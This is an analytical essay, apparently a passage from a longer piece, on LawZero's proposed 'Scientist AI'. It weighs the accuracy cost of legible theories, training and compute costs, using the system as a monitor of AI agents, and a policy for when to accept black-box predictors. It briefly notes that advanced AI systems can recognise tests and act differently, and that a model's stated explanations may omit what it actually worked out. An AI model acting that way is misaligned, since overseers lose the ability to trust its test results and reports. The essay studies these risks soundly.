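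The accuracy gap is an example of what Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, call a "safety tax", meaning whatever people give up to make a system safe, which is mostly performance. The more they have to give up, the stronger the incentive to skip the safety measure. For example, restricting everyone to AI systems as weak as those of 2010 would prevent catastrophes, but many developers would refuse. Dung and Mai add that people may not use even a provably safe system if it performs too poorly.

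The first premise is true of the laws people have found so far. Nobody has a short formula for a protein's shape or for the potency of drugs from different families. But researchers overlooked a good formula for two-dimensional eddies for decades, so some fields may have short laws that nobody has found yet. A field can also have a readable theory that isn't a short equation, such as the table of RNA triplets.

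The second premise holds in some fields much more than in others. No legible method comes close to the networks' accuracy on full-sized proteins, and the cloud-cover equation's typical error was 4.7 percentage points higher than the best network's. But in density functional theory, the best written formula in the comparison was only slightly less accurate than Skala. In 2025, simple addition predicted the effects of changing two genes better than seven networks did. For drugs, the size of the accuracy loss is unknown, because the main comparisons left out carefully built readable models.

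Evidence on the third premise is scarce and mixed. The US weather agency runs a model built on GraphCast although nobody can read it, and drug regulators ask for proof that a medicine works, not for a full explanation. But the cloud-cover researchers put their equation into a working climate model even though their networks had fitted the stored data better. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, the host Rob Wiblin suggested that banks and armed forces might buy a safer but less capable system because they are wary of agents that could do something disastrous. Bengio, who designed the system, agreed that early versions would probably go to such customers, but he has no sales to support this forecast yet.

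The argument applies only to a system that must calculate every answer from a short equation or another theory that people can follow. The system Bengio proposes gets its answers from a neural network, and its theories may contain networks too, so the conclusion would not follow for it even if all three premises were true.

The stricter rule in LawZero's overview could still reduce accuracy, because anything the readable statements leave out cannot affect the answer. For instance, the tropical-rain network used two numbers to describe how storms are organised. If nobody can put what those numbers represent into words, a system that reasons only through verbal statements could not use them.

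### Small losses in a long search

The argument is hardest to answer for drug and materials research, where small losses in accuracy can multiply. Suppose that a company scores a million candidate materials and makes only the one with the highest score. Only about one candidate in 30,000 is good enough, which means at least 4 standard deviations better than average. A readable model accounts for 42% of the variation in quality and a network for 49%. (The gap is about the size of the one between a random forest and the winning entry in Merck's contest, although both of those were black boxes.)

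If quality and errors follow bell curves, the highest of a million scores is typically about 4.9 standard deviations above the average score. The candidate's true quality is lower, because part of its high score is luck. On average it is $4.9r$, where $r$ is the correlation between scores and quality, and it varies around that average with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-r^2}$:

| Model | $r$ | Average quality of the top candidate | Standard deviation | Chance that it is good enough |
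|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | 0.65 | 3.15 | 0.76 | 13% |
| Network | 0.70 | 3.40 | 0.71 | 20% |

Suppose a new battery needs three such materials, each from a separate search. The chance that all three top candidates are good enough is about 0.2% with the readable model and 0.8% with the network. The network's user is about 3.5 times as likely to succeed, although the network explains only 7 percentage points more of the variation.

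Most laboratories would test more than one candidate, however. If a team could test 20 for each material, and each had the same independent chance of success as the top one, it would find all three materials 84% of the time with the readable model and 97% of the time with the network. Both figures are somewhat too high, since candidates further down the list are usually worse. Cheap tests make the network's advantage much smaller, but most of it remains if each test is a clinical trial that takes years.

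A search also tends to favour unusual candidates, which may be unlike anything in the training data. For these candidates, a network's accuracy advantage over a legible theory can shrink or even reverse, as it did when the dark-matter formula predicted the densest clumps better than the network it came from.

A Scientist AI could also use the same network as its rivals. Bengio and colleagues think AI systems specialised in one domain may be enough for much of today's research, and give protein folding as the best-known example. In the 2026 design, an ordinary program called the Scaffold connects the Predictor to the outside world and can call other tools.

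A system that judges one statement at a time has a practical reason to call tools like AlphaFold, because it is badly suited to describing a shape. A protein with 150 amino acids has 11,175 pairs, so asking which pairs touch would take 11,175 questions, while AlphaFold returns the whole structure at once. LawZero's way of labelling data also suits such tools. "AlphaFold produced this structure" is a fact about a program's output, while "the protein has this shape" is a hypothesis, and the Predictor can give it a probability based on AlphaFold's record with similar proteins. A rival that used AlphaFold would then gain no advantage from AlphaFold's accuracy.

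### The cost of a new kind of training

Scientist AI's unusual training method puts it at a greater disadvantage than its readable theories do. Dung and Mai note that it departs from the standard method, in which developers train a model on large amounts of text and then adjust it with human feedback. They think finding out whether the two approaches can be combined would take substantial experimental work.

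The designers acknowledge several gaps. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues claimed that their approach could predict as well as a single large network or better. But they wrote that researchers had tried the methods for weighting theories only on short theories about one domain, and that systems had generally been less successful when they had to learn their world model from data. Go was a favourable example because people could supply the rules. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues states what the labelling software has to achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it, and doesn't test whether current training methods would make the system as capable as intended.

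In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio agreed with Wiblin's rough estimate that using a Scientist AI to monitor an existing AI agent would double the computing cost, because a developer would have to train two models. Bengio thought a monitor could cost less because it only has to predict harm. But according to the 2025 paper, a monitor must be at least as capable as the system it checks, which limits the savings. A Scientist AI that could itself act as an agent would need about as much computing as the best current models, and Bengio said training a full-scale model from scratch would cost billions of dollars. At the time, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy and was negotiating with governments for more.

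LawZero plans to start with models of fewer than 10 billion parameters and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It will also retrain larger existing models with the new method, which is much cheaper but loses the mathematical safety guarantees. Most publicly available models scored lower on benchmarks after LawZero retrained them even slightly, on any data. Bengio suspects that the original developers had tuned those models to the benchmarks. Until LawZero finds a better test, it will be hard to tell how much its own method reduces capability.

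Explanations take computing time too. Averaging over 20 sets of five statements takes about 120 probability estimates (100 for the statements and 20 for the answers), while a direct answer takes one. For a million molecules, that is 120 million estimates instead of a million. A company would do better to screen the molecules with a fast black box, then ask for explanations of only the best few.

Wiblin also raised an older worry that a system that only predicts will fall behind one that can learn by running experiments. Bengio replied that a good predictor can calculate which experiment would best distinguish between two theories, and that people could build an agent on top of it to choose experiments, with a check for harm. This answers the worry in principle, but a competitor whose AI runs its own laboratory without such a check might still learn faster.

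Bengio expects a Scientist AI to be more capable than current systems, because causes tend to work the same way when circumstances change. Wiblin was sceptical, since companies would presumably be investing in the approach if that were true. Bengio answered that the companies don't really understand his work, and he had not yet published its mathematics. He added that fierce competition keeps them focused on small improvements to their current methods. Both explanations are plausible, but a trained Scientist AI would be much better evidence than either.

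### When to accept a black box

If a scientist AI can use black boxes, its developers need a rule for when to allow them. One option is selective legibility, which means requiring readable theories for some tasks while accepting black-box predictors for others. A reasonable version of this policy would accept a black box when four conditions hold:

- **Its output is narrow.** A program that returns only a protein structure can be wrong, but it has little room to mislead anyone about anything else.
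- **An experiment can check the output cheaply.** Errors then waste some laboratory time and do little other damage.
- **Someone has measured its calibration.** Of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence, about 80% should come true. In a test of 400 such predictions, chance typically shifts the result by about 2 percentage points, so a result of 70% would show that the predictor is overconfident.
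- **The new cases resemble the training data.** Otherwise the measured calibration may not apply to them.

A theory would also be required if the prediction concerns new conditions, because nobody can measure the predictor's record there and people have to check its assumptions instead. The same is true if someone will act irreversibly on the prediction, because an experiment would reveal any error too late.

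The third is that the prediction is about people or AI systems. People can change their behaviour in response to a prediction, and they may need to know the reasons to contest a decision about them. Rudin's work suggests that readable models often lose little accuracy on this sort of data. Advanced AI systems can recognise when someone is testing them and behave differently, as Bengio pointed out in the interview, so a good record in tests is weaker evidence about them than about proteins.

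Requiring a theory need not mean ignoring the network. A team can run both and investigate the cases where they disagree. The table applies the policy to four tasks:

| Task | Possible check | Conditions | Cost of an error | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a natural protein's shape to plan an experiment | The experiment itself | Usually close to the training data | A failed experiment | Accept the black box |
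| Choose which of a million molecules to make | A laboratory test of each choice | Partly new | Wasted laboratory work | Accept it for ranking, but require a theory before tests on people |
| Predict cloud cover in a world 4 kelvin warmer | None for decades | New | Climate policies that are hard to reverse | Require a theory |
| Decide whether an AI agent may change a power grid's software | None before the change | Possibly new | Possible blackouts | Require a theory |

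The second task doesn't fully meet the condition about training data. A black box is still reasonable there, because the laboratory will test every molecule it makes and can measure how much less accurate the predictions are for unfamiliar ones.

For clouds, the policy means accepting a larger error under present conditions to get terms that physicists can check one by one. A black box is much easier to justify for daily weather forecasts, because each forecast can be checked against the next day's weather, although record-breaking weather is a partial exception.

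In LawZero's design, a guardrail handles the last task, using the Predictor to estimate the risk of harm. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but the guardrail estimates a 30% chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm, so the system withholds it. The guardrail could make that estimate directly, with no explanation.

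Selective legibility would also require the Explainer's statements. Bengio and colleagues give a good reason to want them. A single wrong number can hide a danger in a direct answer, but hiding it in an explained answer would take a whole chain of statements with consistent probabilities, and their training method penalises inconsistent chains.

### Objections to selective legibility

A readable theory that relies on an opaque tool inherits the tool's errors. Suppose a theory explains a drug's effect by how the drug sits in a protein's pocket, and AlphaFold 3 predicted that position. The explanation could be clear and still wrong, because AlphaFold 3 often still placed molecules in pockets that researchers had altered to prevent binding. If a theory relies on five tool outputs that are each right 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, all five are right only 59% of the time. Checking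 the outputs with a second tool may not help much, because tools trained on the same database often make the same mistakes. The theory should list each tool's output as a separate statement, with the probability that it is right, measured on similar cases, so that readers can see which ones to check by experiment.

Competition could also gradually weaken the policy. A company that accepts a black box for one more task gains some speed or accuracy, which gives its rivals a reason to do the same. Bengio described this pressure in the 80,000 Hours interview, saying that a company that held back a dangerous model could fall out of the race, so taking the risk is rational for each company even if it is bad for everyone. Some movement towards black boxes would be legitimate, since more tasks will meet the four conditions as test results accumulate. To distinguish legitimate changes from those driven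 by competition, developers could write down in advance what evidence would move a task from one group to the other, and let someone outside the company judge that evidence. Drug approval works somewhat like this, since regulators set the standard of evidence and the company has to meet it.

The most serious objection is that the readable statements may not be the real reasons for an answer. Bengio and colleagues accept that the Predictor could contain beliefs that nobody can express as statements. They reply that the Explainer's statements are more than after-the-fact explanations, because their probabilities are used to calculate the answer. Fornasiere and colleagues say the Explainer doesn't have to be trustworthy, because a neutral estimator evaluates what it proposes. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) conceded that the system might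 not report something it has worked out. He also said he could not completely rule out that the statements' meanings might drift during training, so that "the drug reaches the blood" came to mean something else. He suggested testing for drift by comparing the statements' meanings with those in an ordinary language model.

Users could test whether an answer depends on a statement in its explanation by telling the system that the statement is false. In the blood-pressure example, telling the system that the drug does not reach the blood should lower the answer from 32% to 5%. If the answer barely changes, it depended little on that statement. This test can't reveal an influence that no statement mentions, but comparing explained answers with direct ones might. If the direct answer were 60%, either the Predictor would be using something that the explanation leaves out or one of the two answers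 would be wrong. LawZero could compare the average errors of the two kinds of answer on questions that are later settled. If the direct answers were more accurate, the difference would measure how much accuracy the system loses by explaining itself.
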